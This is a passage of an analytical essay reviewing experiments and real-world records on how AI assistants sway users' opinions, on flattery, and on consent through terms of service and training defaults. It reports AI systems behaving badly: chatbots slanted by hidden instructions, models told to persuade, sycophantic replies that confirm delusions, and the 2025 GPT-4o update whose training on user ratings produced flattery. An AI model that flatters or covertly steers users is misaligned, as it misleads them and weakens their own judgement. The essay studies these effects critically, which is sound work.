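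The second experiment fixed a weakness in the 2023 study by measuring opinions weeks in advance. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants who received suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the unaided group didn't move. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

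### Partisan chatbots

Talking with an assistant, as the woman did, is different from accepting grey text. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk freely with a chatbot. Depending on the group, hidden instructions made the chatbot lean liberal or conservative, or left it neutral. Participants had at least three exchanges in each task and about five on average.

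In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover city funds among four departments. They showed the chatbot a first budget, got its comments, asked questions and then submitted a final version. Participants whose chatbot leaned against their own party changed their budgets the most.

| Average change from first to final budget (percentage points) | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
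|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Only some of the changes in the table differed reliably from those with the neutral chatbot. These were the figures for education in both groups, the figures for veterans among Democrats, and the figures for public safety among Republicans.

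All three chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, the liberal one about fairness and vulnerable residents. This difference in emphasis is the closest experimental parallel to a reply that mentions the woman's savings before her boredom. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so some of them were seeking guidance, as she was, though they hadn't asked for a partisan slant.

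In the other task, participants gave their opinions on little-known policies, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, before and after discussing them with a chatbot. Some of the chatbots' leanings had no measurable effect. The conservative chatbot didn't significantly increase Republicans' support for conservative policies, probably because they already supported them. The liberal chatbot didn't increase support for liberal policies more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction.

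That accidental result may be more relevant to real assistants than the planned ones. The neutral chatbot had no instruction to favour either side and declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political test, yet it still shifted participants' views. Perhaps they only learned from it what the Lacey Act does and approved. Without a comparison group that learned about the policies some other way, neither researchers nor participants could tell how much of the shift came from learning and how much from slant in the chatbot's answers.

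More people noticed the bias than in the writing experiments. Of those who used a partisan chatbot, 54% said it was probably or definitely biased, but the study found no significant difference between how much their views changed and how much the other users' views did. The sample was small enough to miss a moderate difference, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI than the general population were somewhat less affected on a few measures, but the same limitations apply to that finding.

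### Models with orders to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved 8.3 points toward the model's position when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when it was told to supply facts and evidence.

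These figures don't measure residual influence, because a developer that secretly gave its assistant a position to argue for on each issue would have done far more than choose a tone. But the study also shows which of a developer's ordinary decisions affect how persuasive a model is. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, although they were thought to be the same size. The difference came from post-training, the stage in which a company shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. The study estimates that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add slightly less than that. So an update not intended to affect persuasion could make an assistant appreciably more persuasive, and someone who had agreed to use the old version would have no way of knowing.

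Giving the model personal information about the participant, a much-feared technique, had very little effect. It added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. This is reassuring about messages tailored to someone's age, party and stated opinions, which is roughly what the models had to work with, but the study didn't test anything like an assistant with a year of a user's complaints in its memory.

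*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. In text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, they moved people's agreement with a British policy position by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations for Save the Children.

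After studying the AI that had beaten them for about eight hours, the debaters still lost by 4.1 points. They caught up only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited it to about 51 words a message. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. Its advantage seems to come from how much relevant material it can produce, which fits the 2025 finding that facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. But in that 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

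This strengthens the case for treating an assistant differently from a well-informed friend, who can't answer every doubt with 300 words of apparently relevant evidence. It also means a developer's influence depends partly on the length of replies, which looks like a matter of style.

### Flattery and the satisfied user

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed conflicts with other people with either a sycophantic assistant, which tends to tell users they are right, or one that doesn't. Participants who used the sycophantic assistant rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. These results give a reason to doubt any claim by a developer that people who like an assistant, trust it and keep returning to it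 have in effect agreed to how it treats them.

This may be because the flattering assistant's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If the woman's assistant had simply agreed that her manager was incompetent, she might well have rated it higher, and she might have skipped the talk with him that it actually recommended.

So the usual signs of satisfaction rose along with an effect that users had not asked for. A company that saw only ratings and return visits would conclude that the flattering assistant was better. If it then trained the next version on those ratings, that version would flatter users more, and their approval would be even weaker evidence that they accepted what the assistant was doing to them. Approval was weak evidence of acceptance in the writing experiments too, since most people there approved of suggestions whose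 slant they hadn't noticed.

None of this shows that satisfied users would object if they knew the assistant was flattering them. Some people want comfort after a quarrel and would knowingly choose a flattering assistant. They have a right to do so as far as their own interests go, but the person they quarrelled with hasn't agreed to it. The experiments also measured what people said they were willing to do, and someone who feels vindicated at first may still apologise a few days later.

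### From a few minutes to a year

The conversations and writing tasks in these experiments usually took six to fourteen minutes, and the participants were mostly paid volunteers from online panels. They had little at stake, and those who divided the city's budget didn't have to live with the result. Fisher and colleagues chose obscure policies partly so that people wouldn't have firm opinions. The woman knows a great deal about her own job and has good reason to think hard about it, so her views should be harder to change. But after several months she may also trust her assistant more than the participants trusted a chatbot they had just met.

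Assistant products are probably less slanted than the experimental assistants were, and their effects are presumably smaller. But simply scaling down the experimental results would not give a reliable estimate, because the effect need not be proportional to the slant. People might even resist a slant less if it is too mild for them to notice.

Long follow-ups are rare. In the first experiment of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Most of the effect had faded, but it is surprising that so much remained a month after a single chat. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and the Williams-Ceci experiments measured only short-term ones. People who use an assistant every day don't have a month away from it for its influence to fade, and one-off sessions can't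 show whether repeated use strengthens the effect or helps them recognise the assistant's habits and ignore them.

The same uncertainty applies to elections. In the invented election, an assistant moved a net one in 100 of its users from one candidate to the other. The 2023 writing assistant changed about ten in 100 answers to a survey question, so one in 100 isn't absurd. But those answers were opinions about social media, given minutes after people had used an assistant with a deliberately strong slant. To change a vote, the influence would have to last until polling day and outweigh party loyalty and everything else the voter hears in the meantime.

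### Whether a warning helps

Informed consent assumes that people who know about an influence can act on that knowledge. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues tested this in their second experiment by warning some participants about the bias before they wrote and telling others afterwards. According to Dolan, neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

Press accounts describe the warning differently. Dolan calls it an explicit warning about the tool's bias, Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American mentions a warning about misinformation. The wording matters because users who are told only that an assistant may be wrong don't know which way to correct for it, as they would if they were told that it leans against the death penalty.

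DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested general and directional warnings on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a common economic misconception, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some saw no message, some saw an even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased, and others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this last warning added political donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

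Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. The milder partisan warning reduced the effect by 23%, and both partisan warnings reduced it significantly more than the even-handed notice did. People can evidently discount an assistant's influence partly if they know which way it supposedly leans.

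The warned participants didn't discount the model's influence very precisely, though. The model made the economists' case to everyone, whichever party they supported, and the warnings weakened its effect whether or not the misconception matched the position of the participant's party. Participants who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more. They seem to have become warier of the source in general, and so gave less weight to sound information as well as to any slant, when proper discounting would have removed only the slant.

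The remaining 72% also doesn't prove that the warning failed. If the economists' arguments were good, people should have changed their minds despite it. The Williams-Ceci result is more troubling, because the suggestions were one-sided by design and had more effect than the same kind of arguments in a list. Warned participants apparently didn't resist the suggestions, even though they had good reason to.

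Warnings have worked better on tasks where people can check the answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. An AI that made systematic mistakes advised them on 60 samples, and they then judged 25 more without it. In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The figures are equivalent, but emphasising the errors made students less likely to follow bad advice or to carry the AI's bias into their later judgements. In the second, even a general warning about errors and biases helped. In the third, people with AI support still made more mistakes than people who worked alone, so the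 protection was incomplete.

These participants could look at the cells and see that the AI was wrong. Someone forming a view on the death penalty can't do that, and the woman deciding whether to resign can't either, at least not for several years. DiGiuseppe and Robison also suggest that allegations of partisan bias may matter less for career advice. The partisan warnings gave the direction of a leaning but not its strength, and offered no way to hear the other side, so they are a limited test of what fuller disclosure could do.

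Even if the woman couldn't discount the caution while reading a reply, knowing about it could help her decide whether to ask the assistant at all, much as a patient decides about an anaesthetic beforehand. The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (*d* = −0.20) and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots. On present evidence, disclosure gives people more control over whether to accept an assistant's influence than over how that influence affects them. Because the strongest warning made people less willing to use AI for this purpose, a developer that wants to keep its users has a reason to prefer the vaguer notice.

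## Studies of how people agree to terms and defaults

A warning about an assistant's leaning helps only people who see it. Most users see a developer's disclosures, if at all, in the terms of service and privacy policy they accept at sign-up. The best-known studies of how people treat such documents predate today's assistants. They concern software shops, websites and a fictitious social network, so they are evidence about the habit of clicking "agree", and only indirectly about ChatGPT or Claude.

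### What people do with the fine print

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two of every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Comparing shops online takes almost no effort and the terms were easy to find, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms.

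Showing people the terms doesn't do much to inform their consent. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. 74% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. All the students then had to view the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They spent 51 seconds on them on average, and half spent about 14 seconds or less. One clause let NameDrop share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and another took the user's first-born child as payment. 98% missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms. Those who refused had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who agreed.

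Older people say they worry more about privacy, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated their experiment in 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) reports that 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4% accepted terms that now required users to hand over a kidney or another "redundant organ".

Participants in both experiments believed that they were evaluating a website, and the older group had read that they could delete the account afterwards. Some may have assumed, correctly, that no court would enforce a term requiring them to give up a kidney. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of what people would sign with a lot at stake. But the software shoppers weren't in an experiment, and they opened the terms even less often.

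Length and layout seem to affect whether people read policies. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of people who saw only a link to a policy ticked the box without opening the policy. People who saw the 451-word policy on the page itself spent close to a minute on it, perhaps half the time needed to read it in full. Obar argues in ProMarket that companies share the blame for the lie people tell when they click "I agree", because companies design sign-up screens that hurry people past the policies.

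People sign up for an assistant in much the same way as participants joined NameDrop, so they probably read just as little of the terms. Someone who is about to tell an assistant about her savings and her manager may read more carefully than someone buying a photo editor, but only a study of assistant users could show that.

### 244 hours a year

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), estimated how long it would take an American to read the privacy policy of every website she visited in a year. They measured the policies of 75 popular sites and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. For the number of sites, they started from monthly figures for people at work and at home and scaled them down, because people return to many of the same sites:

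- one policy: 2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 10 minutes
- sites at work: 59 a month × 12 × 0.66 ≈ 467 a year
- sites at home: 112 a month × 12 × 0.74 ≈ 995 a year
- total: (467 + 995) × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes ≈ 244 hours

Reading everything would take 40 minutes a day, or roughly 240 hours a year, though the paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its own calculation. The least certain figure is the number of sites a person visits, because nobody had measured it over a whole year. Higher and lower assumptions give a range of 181 to 304 hours, and even at the low end nobody could reasonably blame people for not reading everything.

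Lack of time is a weaker excuse for not reading the terms when somebody uses one assistant every day. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policies and help pages from six American developers and found that OpenAI relied on at least six documents to govern its use of chats. Reading six documents at ten minutes each would take the woman who asked about her job an hour. That isn't long for a service she will consult all year, but it would be worthwhile only if she learned something about the advice she was going to get.

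### What the user accepts

The table compares three contracts for individual users. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) on 8 October 2025. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain.

| | OpenAI, outside Europe | OpenAI, Europe | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as agreeing | Using the service | Confirming acceptance, or using the service | Accessing the service |
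| Notice of changes to the service | None promised, unless OpenAI discontinues it | 30 days if the change materially harms the user | None required |
| Notice of changes to the terms | 30 days if the change materially harms the user; otherwise none | 30 days if the change materially harms the user | None required; continued use counts as agreement |
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out, with exceptions |
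| Choice for a user who rejects new terms | Stop using the service | Stop using the service | Stop using the service |

In September, either of the contracts that apply outside Europe would have let OpenAI change, without telling the woman, how its assistant talks about resigning. In Europe, she could argue that the change materially harmed her, but she would have to notice it first, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

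She doesn't agree to a particular way of giving advice in any of the three contracts. The closest clauses are about accuracy. OpenAI's users agree not to treat its answers as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice, and Anthropic's agree to check answers independently before relying on them. Every sentence of a cautious answer about resigning can be accurate, so checking the facts wouldn't reveal that the answer leans toward caution. These clauses also conflict somewhat with designing products to win people's trust, and on Lange's account they wouldn't remove the duties that such a design creates.

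The contracts make users responsible for outsiders' claims. Users of both companies' assistants guarantee that they have all the rights and permissions needed for whatever they type. When the woman called her manager incompetent in March, she in effect guaranteed that she had any permission needed from him, though he had no part in the agreement.

### Training by default

King and colleagues compared six AI developers' policies from May 2025, and took account of a change that Anthropic announced that August. They concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence was thinner for Amazon, whose written policies didn't cover the subject, so they relied on a notice inside its chatbot. Microsoft and OpenAI offered ways to refuse, but Meta offered no clear one. They write that Google gave no clear way to refuse either, but their summary table lists one.

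The companies also differed in how long they kept chats. Google kept them for 18 months by default, or three years if human reviewers had looked at them, while Meta appeared to set no limit. Microsoft stood out for stating that it removed names, addresses and similar details before training.

King and colleagues stress that most people never change a default, particularly one that affects something they can't see. This is a general finding about defaults; they didn't count how many assistant users opt out. The wording of a switch may matter too. OpenAI labelled its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues see as an attempt to make refusing feel selfish. OpenAI may instead have been stating a real benefit, since better models do serve other users, but the label gives only reasons to say yes.

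Anthropic's 2025 change is the clearest example of a company changing a default. Until then, it trained Claude on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced on 28 August that existing users had until 8 October to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic would keep new and resumed chats for five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they didn't.

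Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, whereas King and colleagues called it an abandonment of opt-in. Both descriptions are partly right. Every existing user had to deal with the question, which a buried setting would not have ensured, and people who refused could keep using Claude. But Anthropic's terms now permit training unless the user opts out, so a person who clicks through without thinking may allow training on her data, which would not have happened by default a year earlier.

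Opting out also has limits, because Anthropic still trains on conversations that it flags for safety review and on those that a user rates. If the woman switched training off and later pressed the thumbs-down button under the reply about her savings, she would be using the easiest way to object to an answer, but she would also give up some of her privacy by letting Anthropic train on that conversation.

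### The European test of consent

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main data protection law, sets a higher standard for consent than clicking or continuing to use a service. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, because the person has to do something that clearly expresses agreement.

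Training by default doesn't meet this standard. A user who never opened her settings, or who kept typing after a company posted new terms, has not expressed agreement. A required choice like Anthropic's comes closer, if the user actively chooses and loses nothing by refusing. Specific consent is harder to get, since one setting can cover better coding, better safety filters and whatever else improves a model. Withdrawing consent affects only future training because, as King and colleagues note, nobody can practically isolate what one piece of training data did to a model.

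Developers can avoid the test because the regulation also lets a company use personal data for a "legitimate interest", such as a business need, as long as the person's rights and freedoms don't outweigh it. According to King and colleagues, every company that mentioned the regulation in its policies claimed this basis for collecting data. The claim may be legally sound, though regulators can reject it, as they did for Clearview AI, which collected people's facial data without asking. But a company that chose a legal basis that doesn't require users' agreement is in a poor position to argue that their agreement justifies its conduct.

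Even perfect compliance would leave out most of what concerns the woman, because data protection consent covers the information she gives the company, not the company's influence on her through the assistant. She could understand and approve every use of her chats and still have agreed to nothing about the assistant's caution, its tone or which sources it favours. Developers may publish rules for their models elsewhere, as Anthropic did with Claude's constitution, but publishing rules doesn't amount to asking anyone to accept them.

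Lawmakers could apply the European test for consent to an assistant's influence on its users. For consent to be specific, a user would have to be asked separately how the assistant should lean when advising her on decisions about work or money. For it to be withdrawable, she would have to be able to switch that leaning off mid-conversation. Users' failure to read the terms, which the NameDrop experiments document, is the smaller problem, because even a user who read every word of today's terms would not have been asked about this influence.

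### Who reads for everyone else

Hardly anyone reads a parking contract or an airline's conditions of carriage, and most people come to no harm. Economists have a theory that the small minority who do read them protect everyone else. A seller usually can't tell which buyers have read the terms, so if enough of those buyers would refuse to buy because of a harsh clause, the seller does better to drop it for everybody.

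Some evidence fits the theory. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler examined 647 software licences and found that almost all favoured the seller more than the law's default rules did. If no buyer paid attention to the terms, all the licences might have given buyers only the legal minimum, but some gave more. Sellers' concern for their reputation or fear of lawsuits could also explain this.

The browsing data suggest that the informed minority is too small to influence sellers' terms. If two shoppers in 1,000 open the licence and both leave over a clause, the seller loses 0.2% of its potential customers, and most clauses are worth that loss to the seller. Anthropic's change is also evidence against the idea that informed readers restrain companies. Privacy-minded readers had a good reason to prefer Claude before the change, but Anthropic still adopted its rivals' default. This is a single case, and Anthropic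 may have expected the readers who cared to refuse the new default.

Publicity can work even when few people read the terms, because one journalist can inform many others. OpenAI once let search engines index chats that users had shared, but removed the feature after a public outcry. Reporters can point to a clause or a feature, but nobody can learn from the terms that an assistant makes resigning from a job sound slightly riskier than it is. Experiments suggest that users rarely notice this kind of slant themselves.

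Regulators have a better record, at least on contract terms. OpenAI's European users can sue in their local courts, those in the European Economic Area can withdraw within 14 days, and the company promises reasonable skill and care. Elsewhere OpenAI provides the service "as is" and sends most disputes to private arbitration. European users got these better terms through regulation, not by reading more carefully. But OpenAI can still train on their chats unless they opt out, and their contract covers influence no more than the American one does. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission had made three companies delete improperly used personal data and the algorithms built on it, but King and colleagues knew of no such action against a large developer of language models by 2025.

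Contract terms can harm people who never read them. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) report four studies of contracts that people were deceived into signing. Clauses that people had not read when they signed still had a significant detrimental effect on them when they learned of the fraud. A disclaimer about relying on an assistant might similarly persuade a user who regrets her decision that she has only herself to blame.

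### Bargaining over terms

Some proposals would let companies write the terms but limit which ones they can enforce. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that sellers find out what consumers expect a contract to contain. Terms at least as good as consumers expect would need no special notice. A seller could enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if it appeared in a warning box with a standard government border, with the terms that matter most to consumers at the top.

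This suits assistants rather well. A developer would have to ask users what they think shapes the advice they get. If most of them assumed that nobody had given the assistant a leaning, and it in fact leaned towards caution, the developer would say so in the box, in a sentence short enough to read at sign-up. But the developer would first have to know about the leaning, and users would still have to accept it or go elsewhere.

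Real negotiation would let a user change the terms. McDonald and Cranor describe several early proposals for negotiating over privacy, including Kenneth Laudon's national market in which people would sell companies access to their information, and Hal Varian's contracts for particular uses over a fixed period. No such market appeared, apparently because buyers offered too little. A full record of someone's clicks sold for 40 cents a month, and most people seemed to value their data far more highly. Influence over a user would be even harder to price, because neither side knows how much of it there is.

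Another scheme, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, had websites publish their policies in code so that software could check them against a user's wishes. Popular browsers supported it, but most people never learned that it existed. An AI assistant could now do the same check on ordinary legal prose, though the woman would then depend on one developer's product to find out whether a developer's terms were fair.

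Businesses already get better terms than individuals. King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude enterprise customers' data from training unless the customer opts in, so the woman's employer gets by default a protection that she has to look for. A consumer association or trade union could try to win similar terms for its members, since it could afford a lawyer to read the documents and threaten to move many subscriptions elsewhere at once.

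Such a body might begin by asking for the right to refuse an update. OpenAI already grants this right for changes to its arbitration rules. A user who rejects a change within 30 days keeps her account and the rules she had agreed to. Maintaining an old model for everyone who prefers it would cost far more than maintaining an old clause. But where a default comes from instructions the developer adds to each conversation, rather than from the model's training, the developer could keep the earlier instructions for people who ask for them.

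## Analyses of real conversations and changes in deployed assistants

To refuse an update, a user would have to know what it changed. She won't find this in her contract, but she can sometimes learn it from records of assistants in everyday use. Developers store conversations, outsiders put the same questions to many models and compare the answers, and failed updates leave evidence behind. Unlike participants in most experiments, the people in stored conversations asked about their own marriages and jobs and had to live with the results. Stored conversations also show how often a behavior occurs and in what kinds of conversation. But without a comparison group, they can't show what a user would have decided on her own, and they seldom show whether she minds the assistant's influence.

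### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit his job. Claude would disempower him if it misled him about his suitability for other work, or if it got him to put titles and pay above the creative work he actually cares about. It would also do so if it wrote a cover letter that left out his real motives and he sent it unchanged.

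A transcript seldom reveals a person's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could have one of these effects. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her illness. The doctor could disempower her, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor acts. They don't count deferring to someone as disempowerment in itself, nor losing a skill, as when someone buys a GPS device and forgets how to navigate by the stars.

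Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion. The potential for distorted beliefs is mild if Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot. For value judgements, a mild case is a user who occasionally asks for Claude's opinion, and a severe one is a user who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. For actions, the scale runs from asking "should I send this now?" to handing over decisions in many areas of life. The researchers read summaries of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

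| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases a day, assuming 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Inauthentic value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Actions against one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

The last column is based on a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a volume Sharma and colleagues consider conservative because ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day (100,000,000 × 0.00076). The other two figures come from the same calculation with the rates in the table. All three apply Claude's rates to the hypothetical chatbot, although the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

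The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, as did about 5% of those about health. The rate for software development, which made up some 40% of use, was close to zero. The rate for education and career was below 1%, but this may understate the risk in the woman's case, because the category presumably includes a great deal of homework and CV editing. Professional decisions were also the second most common subject, after personal relationships, when people handed their actions over to Claude.

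Some people had Claude write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Others said that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common in these conversations.

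Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against her own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

### What the study can say about ordinary advice

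The woman's question about resigning would probably count as mild at most. She wanted advice and kept the decision, and every statement in the reply about her savings may have been true. Most residual influence is likewise either in the table's first column or missing from the table. At the assumed volume, mild potential for action distortion alone would arise in about 2.1 million conversations a day (100,000,000 ÷ 47). But people ordinarily ask for advice while keeping the decision, so that figure can't be a count of wrongs. The study is much better evidence about extreme cases than about a cautious default.

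Anthropic says that people in these conversations asked Claude "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and weren't passively manipulated. Claude answered instead of sending the question back to them. Their asking gives some support to a developer's argument from consent. But Anthropic trained the model that answered them, and a different model might have helped the same people work out what they wanted.

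Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which also holds the data. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so one Claude model was largely grading another. The researchers checked the grades against human ratings, and over 95% were within one level of the human rating. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels, and a grade of "moderate" counts as a match for "severe". The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have reached the second stage.

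Outsiders can't check the ratings against the original conversations. This is a bigger worry than concealment, because Anthropic has an interest in low rates but still published results that reflect badly on its product. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis, but doing so would be voluntary, as it was for Anthropic. Lange's duty of care would require this kind of monitoring.

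### Rising rates and approving users

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months, which a release alone wouldn't explain. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

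Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the sample may have changed. As models improve, fewer people press thumbs-down over a failed task, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Anthropic also says its models have become less sycophantic from one generation to the next, which is another reason not to treat the trend as a simple measure of Claude's behavior.

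Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general, which fits the experiments in which people preferred a flattering assistant. Ratings fell below average when a user showed signs of having acted, or judged someone, against her own values, but stayed above average when a user had adopted a false belief. People can regret sending a message once they see its effects. Someone who still believes that the neighbours are spying on her has no reason to give Claude a low rating, so her approval isn't evidence that Claude treated her well.

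Sharma and colleagues accept that the thumbs-up ratings could instead reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. Training on such scores probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't solve it.

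### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Giving users' ratings more weight in training can help make a model flatter them, as OpenAI found in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, one of the scores that training pushes a model to increase. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. ChatGPT started to praise almost any idea, validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. If the woman had asked about her job that weekend, it might have praised resigning at once as courageous.

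Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But a small group of trial users seemed to like it, and the company's release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the model based on the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported complaints from users, AI experts and former executives. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). People therefore had the flattering model for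 about five days, including about three days before the prompt change.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and said that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It hadn't announced the GPT‑4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future. But the terms it introduced the following January don't promise users outside Europe notice of such changes.

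The trial users' approval was a poor guide to what the public would accept. Perhaps each of them saw only a few pleasant replies, whereas the public could compare screenshots and notice that ChatGPT was praising everyone. The public's complaints were also an informal way to contest the update, since the company reversed it within days. This is encouraging, but flattery that extreme is easy to spot. If the update had instead made ChatGPT slightly more cautious about resignations, users would have had little evidence of the change to share in screenshots.

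OpenAI didn't estimate in its explanations how many people acted on the flattering replies, and it would be hard to estimate what those people would have done otherwise. Some users may also have preferred the new personality, but OpenAI didn't ask users before introducing or removing it.

### What counts as a neutral answer

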